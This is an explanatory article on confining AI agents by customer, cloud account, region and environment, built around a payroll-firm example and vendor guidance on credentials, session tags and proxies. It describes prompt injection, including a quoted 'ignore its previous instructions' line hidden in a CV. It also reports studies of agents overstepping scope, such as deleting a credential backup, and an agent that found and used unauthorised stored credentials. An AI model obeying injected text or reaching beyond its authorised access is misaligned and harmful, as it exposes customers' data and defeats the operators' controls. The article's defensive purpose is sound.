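# Partitioning an AI agent's reach into isolated tenants, regions or accounts

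## What does it mean to partition an AI agent's reach?

Partitioning an AI agent's reach means dividing a system into separate parts and giving each running copy, or instance, of the agent access to only one. For example, a payroll software firm with 200 employers as customers might use an AI agent to answer support tickets, correct tax codes, rerun failed pay runs and update employees' bank details. The firm could run one agent with a master credential that opens all 200 customers' records, or 200 instances of the same agent, each with a credential for a single customer. The two setups would look the same on most days, but if an instance misread a ticket and started overwriting bank details, the master credential would let it change records at every employer, while a single-customer credential would limit the damage to one.

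### The basic terms

An agent here is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools over many steps, often without a person approving each one. A tool is a function the model can call to do something outside its own text, such as querying a database or sending a payment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies from four other countries, lists among an agent's attributes its inputs, its goals, the model that picks its actions, and the privileges and tools that carry them out. Partitioning divides the privileges, which an agent holds as credentials such as passwords, keys or tokens that a system accepts as proof that the holder may enter. An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own session, context and credentials, so the payroll firm's 200 instances can share a model and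 a prompt but each hold a different key.

An operator can divide an agent's reach by tenant, account or region. A tenant is one customer of a service that many customers share; the payroll firm has 200. A cloud account is an administrative container for resources and permissions, closed to other accounts unless someone grants access. A region is one of the cloud provider's separate geographic groups of data centres. If the firm kept its European customers in one region and its American customers in another, it could run two instances, one per region, each with a very large share of the reach, or 200 instances, one per customer, each with a small share.

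An agent instance's reach is everything it could read or change with the credentials and network access available to it. Blast radius is the part of a system that a single failure or compromise can harm. The two are often the same, but other controls can make the blast radius smaller than the reach. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but sensitive records it has already read might still leak by another permitted path.

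For reading, at least, one line of notation is enough. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, a paper on agents in services with many tenants, start from the entitlement E(p), the full set of tenants that a user or credential p may access. If Rows(t) is the data of tenant t, an attacker who takes over an agent acting for p can reach

Reachable(p) = the union of Rows(t) over every t in E(p).

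This expression doesn't depend on which customer's ticket the agent is handling. An instance at the payroll firm may work only on a question from customer 17, but if its credential covers 200 customers, one successful attack reaches the data of all 200. Partitioning shrinks E(p) to a single tenant.

### From ship bulkheads to cloud cells

The idea comes from shipbuilding, where bulkheads divide a hull into watertight compartments so that a breach floods only one and the ship stays afloat. Software engineers borrowed it long before they applied it to AI agents. Nygard's *Release It!* (2007), a handbook on running software in production, includes a design pattern called *Bulkheads*, whose most common form is physical redundancy. With four independent servers, a hardware fault in one leaves the others working.

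Cloud providers developed this into cell-based architecture. The standard description is *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024), a white paper first published in September 2023 by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, which had been building its own services this way for more than a decade. Each cell is a complete copy of a service that can run on its own. It shares no state with other cells and handles a fixed portion of the requests. In the paper's example, 10 cells serve 100 requests, and when one cell fails, 90% of the requests are unaffected.

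Three other parts make this work:

- The partition key is the value that decides which cell a request belongs to, a customer number for instance. AWS advises choosing a key that follows the "grain" of the service, so that few requests need more than one cell. Payroll has an obvious grain, since nearly every task concerns one employer.
- The router reads the key and forwards the request. AWS wants this layer as thin as possible, because every cell depends on it and a fault there can hit all of them.
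- The control plane is the administrative layer that creates, updates, moves and removes cells.

At the payroll firm, the router would be a short program that reads the customer number on an incoming ticket and starts an agent instance in that customer's cell. It should be ordinary code rather than a language model. AWS keeps business logic out of the router because simple code is easy to test and predict. A language model would be neither, and someone might also manipulate it into choosing the wrong cell. When customer 201 signs up, the control plane would create a new credential and a new environment.

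In its white paper, AWS asks whether it is better for every customer to suffer a 5% failure rate or for 5% of customers to suffer total failure. Using cells means choosing the second. Whether that is right depends on the service, and AWS warns that cells cost more and need specialised tools to run.

### Dividing authority as well as load

According to the white paper, AWS designed its cells to contain different problems, mainly overload and faulty deployments. Dividing the load is enough for that purpose. If ten copies of a conventional service all hold the same credential, which can open any of their ten databases, and copy 3 crashes, copy 4 still serves its customers. AWS encourages a separate cloud account for each cell, but a cell can contain a crash without one.

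But an agent in copy 3 with that same credential can do harm in all ten cells, however well the operator has separated the servers. An agent cell therefore has to divide authority, which means limiting the records the credential opens and the systems the network lets the instance contact. If a firm runs a separate agent process for each customer but gives every process a credential that opens all customers' records, it has divided only the workload.

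AWS argues that dividing a system into cells improves availability because small cells are easier to test and quicker to repair. Without those advantages, a system with n cells might be expected to have n times as many failures, each with 1/n of the impact, leaving total availability unchanged. Partitioning an agent's reach limits damage more directly. The payroll firm handles the same tickets whether or not it partitions, so the number of runs that go wrong should stay roughly the same, while the most that any one of them can damage drops from 200 customers to one. This holds as long as the runs go wrong separately; a defect in the model that all 200 instances share could affect every cell at once.

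### What an agent does that a faulty service does not

A faulty service stays where its operators put it. An overloaded pay calculator in one cell, for example, can't find the password to another cell. OpenAI's guide makes a similar comparison between conventional software and an agent, using invoices. The software processes invoices that match its rules and stops at anything else. The agent might notice that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, infer that renewing it would keep the invoices moving, and attempt the payment. The vendor and the amount may both fall within its permissions, so a valid credential would make the payment possible even though nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

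An agent can overstep its task without any attacker. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents harmless tasks in 500 test scenarios and counted the runs in which the agent did something outside the authorised scope. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish and the only backup of a set of production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the backup. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overreached in 0.0% of runs when the prompt spelled out the permitted scope and in 17.1% when the researchers removed only that passage. The software around the model mattered even more than the wording of the prompt. Overreach occurred in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs with the product that tends to stop and ask before continuing, and in 5.4% to 27.7% with the other three.

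The 0.0% is a good argument for using clear instructions to prevent honest mistakes, but people who write support tickets don't spell out scope. A customer who writes "Please remove the duplicate employees" won't add that other employers' records are off limits, because it would never occur to them that the agent could see those records.

An agent can also look for a way round an obstacle, such as by using another credential. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes an agent that, after its job was unable to read its files, found and used stored credentials that the user had not authorised. OpenAI said the overall rate of such behaviour was low. A narrow credential therefore doesn't confine an instance to its cell if the instance can also reach a broader one, because it can then do whatever the broader credential allows.

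The tendency varies by model, and it may be shrinking. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and can go beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and the newer GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The difference matters when choosing a model, but it doesn't remove the need for a boundary. As Baig and colleagues explain, an agent's choices can differ from run to run, so passing any number of trials can limit the estimate of how often it fails but can't show that it never will. The test also doesn't cover outsiders who write to the agent.

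### Outsiders who can write to the agent

Prompt injection is an attempt to make a model follow an attacker's instructions by placing them in text the model will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may treat that line as an instruction.

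Older software had a problem that looks much the same. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart, so that the database never treats what a user typed as a command. No equivalent exists for language models. A model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in that stream marks one part as binding and another as mere content. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, calls these models "inherently confusable", and advises operators to limit what a deceived model can do, with safeguards that do not themselves depend on a model. (Security engineers know the general problem as the confused deputy, a program with wide authority that someone without that authority induces to use it.)

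His article also repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. This is close to a definition of partitioning. An agent reading a ticket from customer 17 would then have only customer 17's access. If the ticket contains a hidden instruction to export every employer's salary list, the agent might try to obey, but it could export only customer 17's list.

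Taken strictly, though, the rule requires more than partitioning by customer. The hidden instruction may come from an employee of customer 17, in a note attached to an expense claim. That employee has no right to see a colleague's salary, but the agent reading the note can see the salaries of the whole company. The partition protects the other 199 employers from this person but does not protect customer 17.

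A compromise can also spread through the environment agents run in. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors imagine a support system, similar to the payroll firm's, in which an agent sorts tickets and looks up account information. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component that the organisation gave broad access at start-up. The agent keeps relying on old permission checks and performs account functions that should have required a new check. Because the agents are poorly isolated from one another, the attacker then moves on to those that handle billing and refunds. The agencies advise organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access. Their scenario suggests why each instance in a partition needs its own environment as well as its own credential.

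### Two other limits

Partitioning determines whose resources an agent's actions can touch. Operators also limit how many actions an agent may take and which kinds, and people easily run these together with partitioning because all three make an agent less dangerous. At the payroll firm, each limit used alone leaves a different hole:

| Limit used alone | What it settles | What a misbehaving instance could still do |
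| --- | --- | --- |
| A credential for one customer | Whose records | Overwrite every bank detail at one employer |
| A cap of 50 changes per run | How many actions | Change one bank detail at each of 50 employers |
| Read-only access | Which kinds of action | Read, and perhaps leak, the salaries at all 200 employers |

Published guidance also keeps them apart. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation*, advice for companies whose customers share an agent, covers isolation policies separately from throttling, which stops one customer from using up capacity that the others need. OpenAI lists runaway execution as a separate class of failure and calls for enforceable limits on execution. It also distinguishes between kinds of action, noting that searching tickets, changing records, sending messages outside the company and administering a service carry different risks, even when one familiar tool offers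 all four.

The payroll firm would probably want all three limits. A cap on changes keeps a looping instance from working through customer 17's entire staff before anyone looks, and an approval step for bank details catches some incorrect changes to them. The partition can do neither, because an instance can ruin customer 17's payroll with customer 17's own credential without leaving its cell.

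## Should the boundary follow the customer, the account, the region or the environment?

The payroll firm could base its cells on any of several existing divisions. It holds records for 200 customers, runs its servers in cloud accounts spread over two regions, and keeps a staging environment, where engineers try out changes, separate from the production environment that customers use. It could also sort its customers into fixed groups, or shards, such as ten groups of 20. For an agent that answers support tickets and edits payroll records, the customer is usually the right unit, because a ticket concerns one employer and the agent needs only that employer's records to deal with it. The other boundaries stop different failures, and an operator can use several together.

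| Boundary | What enforces it | What it stops | What it lets through | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | A credential that opens one customer's records | A run for customer 17 changing or leaking customer 18's records | Damage to customer 17 | 200 sets of permissions to create and test |
| Shard | A credential, and often separate storage, for each group | Damage outside the group of 20 | Damage and leaks among the 20 | Assigning customers to groups and moving them later |
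| Cloud account | The provider, which refuses outside requests unless someone has granted access | A compromise or misconfiguration spreading to other accounts | Damage to every customer whose data is in the account | More accounts, roles and network links to manage |
| Region | A regional condition in the agent's permissions | Requests to services in other regions | Damage to every customer in the region, and some effects in other regions | Features that depend on another region stop working |
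| Production against staging | Separate accounts and credentials | A test run changing live payroll | A production agent's mistakes, at any customer | A second environment, with safe test data |

Each limit added to a credential narrows what it can reach. If 120 of the firm's customers were European, a credential for European production would open 120 customers' records, and adding a condition for customer 17 would cut that to one. Separate credentials add up, so an instance with one key for customer 17 and another for the whole staging environment can reach everything that either key opens. If staging contains a copy of last month's payroll, limiting the first key to customer 17 does very little to restrict what the instance can read.

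### Silo, pool and bridge

A firm that draws the boundary around each customer still has to decide how much of the system each customer gets to itself. AWS's *Building multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a guide to the company's managed service for running agents, describes silo, pool and bridge models.

In the silo model, each customer has its own copy of everything the agent uses, including the runtime in which the agent's code executes, the gateway through which it calls tools, its memory and its data stores. Each runtime also has its own role, which is AWS's term for an identity with a set of permissions that a program can take on. A request passes through these steps:

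1. The user logs in and receives a signed token that names the customer.
2. A proxy looks up which agent deployment belongs to that customer and forwards the request there.
3. The runtime verifies the token and refuses any customer other than its own.
4. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway verifies the token again and confirms that the gateway, too, belongs to this customer.

If an error in the lookup sent customer 18's request to customer 17's agent, the third step should stop it.

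Silos are the most work to run. When a customer signs up, the control plane must create a full set of resources, whereas a pool only links the new customer to existing ones, as DevelopersIO's *[REPORT] Building Multi-tenant SaaS Agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains. AWS still considers the silo the right choice for work where security or compliance is critical. Axonius, a cyber security company, already ran hundreds of isolated customer environments, according to AWS's *How Axonius built secure multi-tenant AI agents on Bedrock AgentCore*. It chose the silo model and gave each customer a dedicated agent, as ZenML's *Multi-Tenant AI Agent Deployment with Secure Isolation Using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) reports. So 200 silos would be plausible for the payroll firm, particularly if it already keeps its customers' systems apart.

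In the pool model, all customers share the runtime, the gateway, the memory store and the databases. Each session still runs in its own microVM, a lightweight virtual machine with a private file system, which lowers the risk that one session will read files left by another. But the microVM doesn't separate customers' data in a shared database, so the operator relies on credentials and filters that carry the customer's identity. AWS says a pool may be the only option for a provider with many small tenants, but warns that it requires more rigorous testing of access rules and more work to attribute costs.

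A sample system in AWS's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants* serves clinics and hospitals from a shared pool of resources, with different protection for different parts of the system. A user's login token identifies the clinic. Before the agent reads stored conversations, its code requests a temporary credential, valid for 15 minutes, with tags for the clinic, the user and the service tier. The tools that read patient records request a similar credential. AWS's permission system rejects a query for clinic B's records if the credential is tagged for clinic A, regardless of the application code.

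Document search in the same system has a weaker boundary. The documents of several clinics share one index, and the search tool adds a filter to each query to limit the results to the current clinic's documents. If a programmer left the filter out of a new version of the tool, the search could return another clinic's notes.

Even the tagged credentials depend on code in the shared runtime. The sample's rule for requesting them requires a clinic tag but accepts any non-empty value, so the runtime can get a credential for any clinic. That is safe while ordinary code fills in the tag from the verified login, but an agent that could run its own code under the runtime's role could request another clinic's credential. AWS's guidance on tenant isolation shows an alternative, where a separate tool server obtains the credential for the tenant. In a silo the problem hardly arises, because the runtime's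 role covers only one customer.

The bridge model combines dedicated and shared components. A provider might give premium customers their own runtime, gateway and memory while standard customers share theirs, or it might give every customer a separate runtime but share the gateway. AWS recommends choosing component by component. In its example, the provider of an agent for security analysts could share the runtime but give each customer a separate gateway to that customer's email and other systems. Customers' demands can also force a mixture. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* notes that some customers want to call the agent from their own AWS accounts and others insist that traffic stay on a private network.

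The model's name is therefore a poor guide to an instance's reach. Separate runtimes for all 200 customers would achieve little if they shared a gateway that held a master key for bank details and accepted any customer number. A pool would be safer, despite sharing almost everything, if each credential opened only one customer's records. The firm should first separate the tools that can do the most harm, such as the one that changes bank details. Search over public help articles can stay in a pool.

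### Groups of customers

A shard is a compromise between one cell per customer and one cell for everybody. The firm could give each group of 20 customers its own database and agent runtime, with a credential for that database. An agent that deleted the database would then harm 20 customers, and the firm would maintain ten environments instead of 200.

Grouping customers into shards is a reasonable way to contain crashes and accidental deletions, but it is much less useful against leaks. If customer 17 hides an instruction in a ticket and the agent's credential covers the shard, the agent could send customer 17 the salaries of the 19 other employers in it. Losing 20 databases is clearly better than losing 200, but customers take for granted that a payroll provider won't disclose their salaries to another customer, so even one such leak is a failure. The rule that a model's privileges should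 drop to the level of whoever wrote the text it is reading also rules out a credential for a whole shard.

The firm can avoid this by dividing its infrastructure into shards and using customer-specific credentials within each shard. AWS's clinic sample takes a similar approach. It groups customers into basic and premium tiers, each with its own runtime, file storage and document index, and applies clinic-level limits within each tier. However, most premium customers are hospitals and specialty centres, so a fault in that tier could affect the largest customers together. A firm that cares mainly about containing damage would do better to spread its large customers across shards. How small the groups should be depends on how often failures affect several groups at once.

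### Separate cloud accounts

AWS calls accounts the "foundational security boundary" of its cloud. Separate accounts are safer than conditions within a shared database when an engineer forgets something. Forgetting to filter a shared table by customer number may expose every row, while forgetting to grant access between accounts results in a refused request. AWS lists misconfiguration, malicious activity and application faults among the problems that separate accounts can contain.

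But accounts separate customers only if the firm puts them in different accounts. If all 200 databases are in one account, a role that can open every database there still reaches every customer. Giving each customer an account would fix this, but the firm would have to manage 200 accounts, each with its own roles, network connections and monitoring. Accounts also have separate quotas and limits on request rates, as AWS's *Best practices for a multi-account environment* explains. A looping agent in customer 17's account would therefore use up only that account's allowance.

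Access between accounts can undo this separation. Companies often set up a role in each account for a central tool to use, and an agent with permission to take on 200 such roles can reach all 200 accounts, as if it held a master credential. The operator must therefore count the roles an instance can obtain as well as those it starts with.

### Why a region alone doesn't confine an agent

Regions separate infrastructure well. They have different buildings, power and networks, and AWS runs an independent copy of its permission-checking system in each one. But an agent crosses a boundary by sending a request with a valid credential, and an AWS credential is usually valid in more than one region.

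AWS checks every request through its Identity and Access Management (IAM) system. According to AWS's documentation, one control plane in Northern Virginia manages identities and permissions for all of AWS's commercial regions, and IAM copies each change to every region the customer has enabled. If the payroll firm creates a role for its European support agent, the role will also exist in the American region.

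Temporary credentials don't solve the problem. AWS issues them through a token service with an address, or endpoint, in each region, but a credential from the Frankfurt endpoint can also be used in other regions. According to the service's documentation, session tokens from regional endpoints "are valid in all AWS Regions". AWS recommends the regional endpoints for speed and resilience, and tells customers who want to control which roles can use a region to do so through permissions. According to an older post on AWS's security blog, however, credentials from GovCloud (US), its cloud for American government work, and from its Beijing region work only in the region that issued them.

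So a commercial region limits an agent only if the operator writes the region into the agent's permissions. AWS provides the condition aws:RequestedRegion, which checks a request's target region against a list of permitted regions. In a sample policy from AWS's reference, a user can view servers in any region but change them only in Ireland, London or Paris. The payroll firm could restrict its European agent's role to Frankfurt in the same way. A request from that agent to a database service in Ohio would then fail, even though the role is valid there.

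AWS documents two gaps in this condition. First, it controls which regional endpoint the agent can call, but some operations have effects in other regions. For example, an agent allowed to change storage settings in Frankfurt could set up a rule that copies files to a bucket in another region. Second, some global services, including IAM, have a single endpoint in Northern Virginia, so a rule that denies everything outside Frankfurt also blocks them. Operators commonly exempt these services from regional rules, but an agent with permission to edit IAM policies might then remove the regional condition from its own role. The payroll firm can easily avoid both problems by not letting its support agent configure replication or edit permissions, since the agent doesn't need to do either.

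The condition also applies only to requests that go through IAM. If the agent holds an ordinary database password or a key to a bank's payment service, that credential works from anywhere the network allows.

Regional independence can make a misbehaving agent harder to stop. AWS warns that if a fault cuts a region off from the global IAM endpoint, a customer might be unable to change or remove permissions, and recent changes might not take effect. Existing long-term keys would keep working in the region indefinitely, and programs could keep requesting new temporary credentials for at least 24 hours.

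### Where the law makes the region the natural unit

Data-residency rules limit where an organisation may keep or process certain data. Russian law, for instance, requires companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data in databases inside Russia. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area, but doesn't generally require storage in Europe. Many customers go further in their contracts and name the country or region that must hold their data. Payroll records contain names, salaries and bank details, so such rules apply to them.

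A customer boundary is not enough here by itself. If an agent working for a German employer copied that employer's payroll to a log in Ohio, it would stay within its customer's cell but might still break the rule. The firm would also want a regional boundary to limit where an instance may work, while the customer boundary limits whose records it may open.

AWS lets a company restrict requests by region on both the caller's side and the resource's side. A company can deny requests outside chosen regions for a whole group of accounts, although some global services, including IAM, are exempt, according to AWS's *Controls that enhance data residency protection*. In November 2025, AWS (2025) added a condition that can make a resource, such as a storage bucket, accept private connections only from networks in particular regions. Only certain AWS services support it. This resource-side control matters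 for agents because it doesn't depend on every agent's permissions being correct.

Data can also leave a region through the language model. An agent reads a record by including it in a prompt, so the record travels to wherever the model runs. AWS DevOps Agent, which investigates faults in cloud applications, stores its data in the region where the customer set it up but may process prompts elsewhere. According to AWS, requests from the European Union stay within the Union, while those from the Singapore, Mumbai and São Paulo regions may go to any region in the world. A company's own regional rules don't affect this routing. An operator bound only to keep data in the European Union could accept that arrangement, but one whose contract specifies Germany would need to check whether its prompts stay there.

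Regional rules can also break the agent. Yoshida's *If you're using Bedrock in a Control Tower environment* describes calling a Claude model through Bedrock, AWS's model service, with a feature that spreads requests across regions. The company's regional rule blocked the call because the request involved a model in Ohio. Yoshida's remedy combined a regional rule for the group of accounts with a custom policy that allowed those calls. This leaves a small gap in the boundary that the operator should know about.

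### Production and staging

For AI agents, separating production from staging mainly limits the damage from experiments. When the firm tries a new model or prompt, it doesn't yet know how the agent will handle an ambiguous ticket. If the agent overwrites every bank detail in staging, it damages only test data. AWS recommends isolating production environments and their data, with separate groups of accounts for development and testing, so that the account boundary enforces the separation.

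An environment boundary doesn't limit an agent that the firm has already released. Such an agent belongs in production, and if its credential covers all 200 customers, a failure could affect all of them. Staging also has to be free of production data and credentials. Engineers who want realistic tests may copy live records into staging, where access rules tend to be looser, or leave a production key in a configuration file. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that found and used stored credentials is a good reason to search staging for such keys before running an agent there. The extra cost is a second environment and invented payroll data good enough to test on.

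### How AWS draws the boundary for its own agent

DevOps Agent shows how an operator can combine accounts and environments. Customers limit the agent's reach by creating an Agent Space, which AWS's *What are DevOps Agent Spaces?* defines as a logical container for the tools and infrastructure the agent can access. A company can have many spaces, each with its own list of cloud accounts, connections to outside tools and permitted users. Investigation records in one space can't be seen from the others.

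A space identifies each account by its number and a role in that account. The operator creates a primary role in the account that hosts the space and a secondary role in each additional account. During an investigation, the agent uses these roles to read logs, list servers and work out how an application's parts depend on one another. By default it can use them in multiple regions, so a space that lists one account may still span several continents unless the operator adds the regional condition.

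The permissions on those roles set the boundary. DevOps Agent also draws a map of the application, but AWS cautions that the map doesn't show everything the agent can access and that only IAM policies truly limit that access. Spaces are less separate in their connections to some outside tools. A company registers GitHub once for the whole hosting account, and all the spaces in that account share the connection, though each selects which code repositories it will use. Two spaces with separate cloud roles can therefore still depend on the same GitHub authorisation. Hosting them in different accounts would give each its own.

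In its advice on where to draw a space, AWS starts from the teams that answer when something breaks. An on-call team already has a set of systems to look after, and AWS suggests giving the agent access to the same accounts, with production apart from everything else. It works through an online shop with five accounts:

| Environment | Accounts | Agent Space |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production | One for the website, one for the application's interface and functions, one for the databases | EcommerceProd |
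| Staging | One for all resources | EcommerceNonProd |
| Development | One for all resources | EcommerceNonProd |

The production team runs the first space and the non-production team runs the second. Neither space strictly follows account boundaries. Three accounts share the production space because a fault in one can cause symptoms in another. If an overloaded database in another account slows the checkout pages, an agent confined to the website's account might see requests timing out and never find the cause.

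AWS claims more generally that an agent misses root causes if its space is too narrow, and investigates more slowly if its space is too broad because it has more combinations of resources to consider. AWS bases this on its experience with early customers and its own teams but gives no measurements, such as how often the agent found the cause with one account and with three, or how much longer an investigation took with 50. The first part of the claim is nearly self-evident, since an agent can't read logs it has no access to. The second part is plausible but too imprecise to help anyone choose between five accounts and 20.

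AWS proposes a test in which the operator starts an investigation with a symptom such as slow checkout, watches which resources the agent queries, and checks whether it finds the cause. The operator adds accounts if the agent lacked context and removes some if performance suffered. This procedure tends to widen the space, because a missed cause is obvious, while an account that the agent can read but never needs causes no visible problem until an attacker uses it. An operator should therefore also remove accounts that past investigations never touched, even when the agent is fast enough. Keeping many small spaces need not require a large team, since AWS describes a few engineers managing more than 1,000 of them from templates.

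DevOps Agent's spaces can be fairly broad because its built-in tools can't change infrastructure. They only read, apart from opening tickets and support cases. The payroll firm's support agent needs narrower boundaries, since changing records is much of its job. Matching those boundaries to on-call teams would also be a mistake, because the team on call for production looks after all 200 customers, and the agent would end up with the master credential again.

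The firm could sensibly set different boundaries for two kinds of agent. An agent that investigates outages could read logs and performance data across the production accounts in one region, because the databases and servers it examines serve many customers. Agents that handle tickets would each have a credential for one customer. The firm would then need to watch the logs, because they can carry customer data across the boundary. AWS states that DevOps Agent doesn't filter out personal information and recommends removing it before it reaches the logs. If the payroll software writes each employee's salary to a shared log whenever a pay run fails, the investigating agent can read the salaries at all 200 employers without opening any payroll records.

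## How is an agent instance confined to one cell?

Suppose a payroll manager at customer 17 logs in to the payroll firm's website and asks the agent to correct an employee's tax code. The firm wants the agent instance handling the request to reach only customer 17's records, even if the model misreads the request or the request contains a hidden instruction. Ordinary software therefore has to identify the customer before the model reads anything, and each later step has to rely on that identification rather than on anything the model produces.

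### From login to the right cell

The router gets the customer number from the signed token that the manager receives at login. Anyone who holds the token can read the number, but changing it from 17 to 18 would invalidate the signature. Writing "I work for customer 18" in the ticket would have no effect, because the router reads only the token.

A valid signature proves who issued the token, but the service that receives it must also check that the holder may see the requested data. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems, once lacked this check. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29903 · Microsoft · Azure Sre Agent* (2026), the service accepted valid tokens without checking that the caller was authorised for the target tenant. People in other organisations could therefore see credentials and watch an agent's commands, reasoning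 and tool calls in real time. MITRE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-32173* (2026), lists its severity as 8.6 out of 10.

Once the router has identified the customer, it opens or resumes a session. In AgentCore, AWS's managed service for running agents, each request carries a session identifier, and AWS sends all requests with the same identifier to the same microVM. However, AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* explains that AWS doesn't check which user an identifier belongs to and leaves that to the operator's code. If the router mistakenly attached the manager's request to customer 18's open session, the manager would reach an instance with customer 18's conversation in its context, even though the microVM was working as designed. The firm should therefore store a customer number with every session identifier and compare that number with the token on each request.

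### Why a virtual machine rather than a container

A new session starts in a new microVM. Containers are cheaper and more familiar, but they separate instances less well because all containers on a server share the same kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which programs call whenever they open a file, claim memory or send data over the network. Each container has its own view of files and running programs, but if the kernel has a bug that lets a program take control of it, a program in customer 17's container can take over the whole server, including customer 18's container.

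A microVM has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualisation hardware keeps its memory separate from that of other virtual machines. A program that takes over this kernel controls only that microVM. To escape, it would need to exploit another flaw, this one in the software that runs the virtual machines. That software is harder to attack because it emulates only a few simple devices.

The extra protection matters most when an agent writes and runs its own code, because nobody reviews that code first. If the payroll agent could only call five fixed tools, a container would be much easier to justify. gVisor is a middle option that handles most of a container's requests with a substitute kernel. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company uses gVisor for code its chatbot runs on company servers, and a full virtual machine for an agent on users' desktops.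 Anthropic says these established tools held up and the weak points were parts it had built itself, such as a network proxy. The payroll firm should therefore probably spend more time testing its own router and proxy than comparing virtual machines.

Operators can also lose the separation by choosing a different kind of hosting. InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an option AWS added in August 2026 to run agents on ordinary cloud servers that AWS manages, for work that doesn't fit AgentCore's eight-hour limit on a microVM. Classmethod, a cloud consultancy, notes that several agent runtimes can share one of these servers, so a firm using this option would need to keep different customers' runtimes on different servers.

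Starting a new environment for every session takes time, but an operator can avoid some of the delay by starting one only when the model needs it. Anthropic used to start a container before the model could begin any session, even one that never needed to run code. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic moved the model's control loop outside the container, so that a container starts only when the model calls for one. The median wait for the first piece of a response fell by roughly 60%.

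### A credential the agent never holds

AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code inside a microVM, even a new one, can fetch the credentials of the runtime's role from a local address. If that role can open all 200 customers' records, so can the instance, however well the microVM separates it from other instances. AWS also warns that the permissions its command-line tool generates are too broad for production. The payroll firm should give the runtime's role permission to call one other component and very little else.

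That component is a credential proxy, a service outside the agent's environment that attaches real credentials to approved requests. To correct the tax code, the agent calls a tool with the employee's number and the new code. The tool sends its request with a placeholder in place of a credential. The proxy looks up the placeholder's session, finds that it is for customer 17, and checks that this session may make this request. It then forwards the request with a real credential and returns only the result. An attacker who persuaded the agent to reveal everything it held would get a placeholder that is useless anywhere else.

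Anthropic adopted a similar design for its hosted agents. In the earlier version, code written by its model Claude ran in the same container as the credentials, so an injected instruction could expose them just by making Claude read its own environment. Anthropic considered narrowing the credentials instead, but its engineers objected that this assumes limits on what Claude can do with a restricted token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. The company now keeps tokens for many outside tools in a vault. Claude calls these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling tools. A proxy receives a token tied to the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and makes the call.

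This is a good argument for a proxy, but the credentials behind the proxy should still be narrow. If the proxy held a master key and a bug let customer 17's session submit customer 18's number, the proxy would open customer 18's records, because the database accepts that key for every customer.

### How AWS narrows the credential

On AWS, the proxy can get a narrow credential by assuming a role, which means asking AWS's token service for temporary use of that role's permissions. The proxy can limit those permissions to one customer in two ways.

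One way is to send a session policy, a list of permissions for this session only. AWS defines the result as an intersection:

Permissions of the session = permissions of the role ∩ permissions in the session policy.

A session policy can remove permissions that a session would get from its role, but it can't add any. If the role can read and write files for all 200 customers and the session policy allows only customer 17's files, the session can access only those files. If a faulty session policy also allowed deleting databases, the session still couldn't delete them, because the role doesn't have that permission.

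The other way is to write the limit into the role's policy once, with a blank for the customer, and fill in the blank for each session with a tag. At the payroll firm, the policy could look like this:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::payroll-files/${aws:PrincipalTag/TenantID}/*"
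  }]
}
```

It allows the session to read and write objects in a storage bucket called payroll-files, but only in the folder whose name matches the session's TenantID tag. AWS describes how the tag can come straight from the user's login. Applied to the tax-code request, the steps are these:

1. The proxy sends the manager's signed token to AWS's token service and names the role it wants.
2. The token service verifies the signature and copies the customer number into a session tag.
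3. It returns a temporary credential that carries the tag.
4. The proxy signs the storage request with that credential and sends it.
5. AWS puts 17 in the blank, compares the result with the requested file, and refuses anything outside customer 17's folder.

The last step enforces the boundary again, in a system that neither the agent nor the proxy controls. If a bug in the proxy produced a request for customer 18's folder, that system would reject the request.

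Isolation depends partly on whether the application or the token service fills in the tag. Under an older method, the application verifies the token, extracts the customer number and requests a credential with that tag. Every application then contains sensitive code that could tag a session for any customer, which was the weakness in the AWS clinic sample. When the token service copies the number from the signed token, a program that holds only customer 17's token can't get a credential for customer 18 in this way. The firm would also have to make sure the role rejects the older method.

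Tags also save administrative work. Many companies write a separate policy for each tenant. In *Isolating SaaS Tenants with Dynamically Generated IAM Policies*, Tarr warns that these policies become unwieldy and can push an account towards its limits. He suggests generating them when a program needs them. AWS points out that with tags, one role can serve any number of tenants. The payroll firm could manage 200 policies, but a single policy is easier to check.

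AWS says its temporary credentials last at least 15 minutes. Correcting a tax code takes about a second, so a stolen credential would still work long after the call ended. This is another reason to keep credentials in the proxy.

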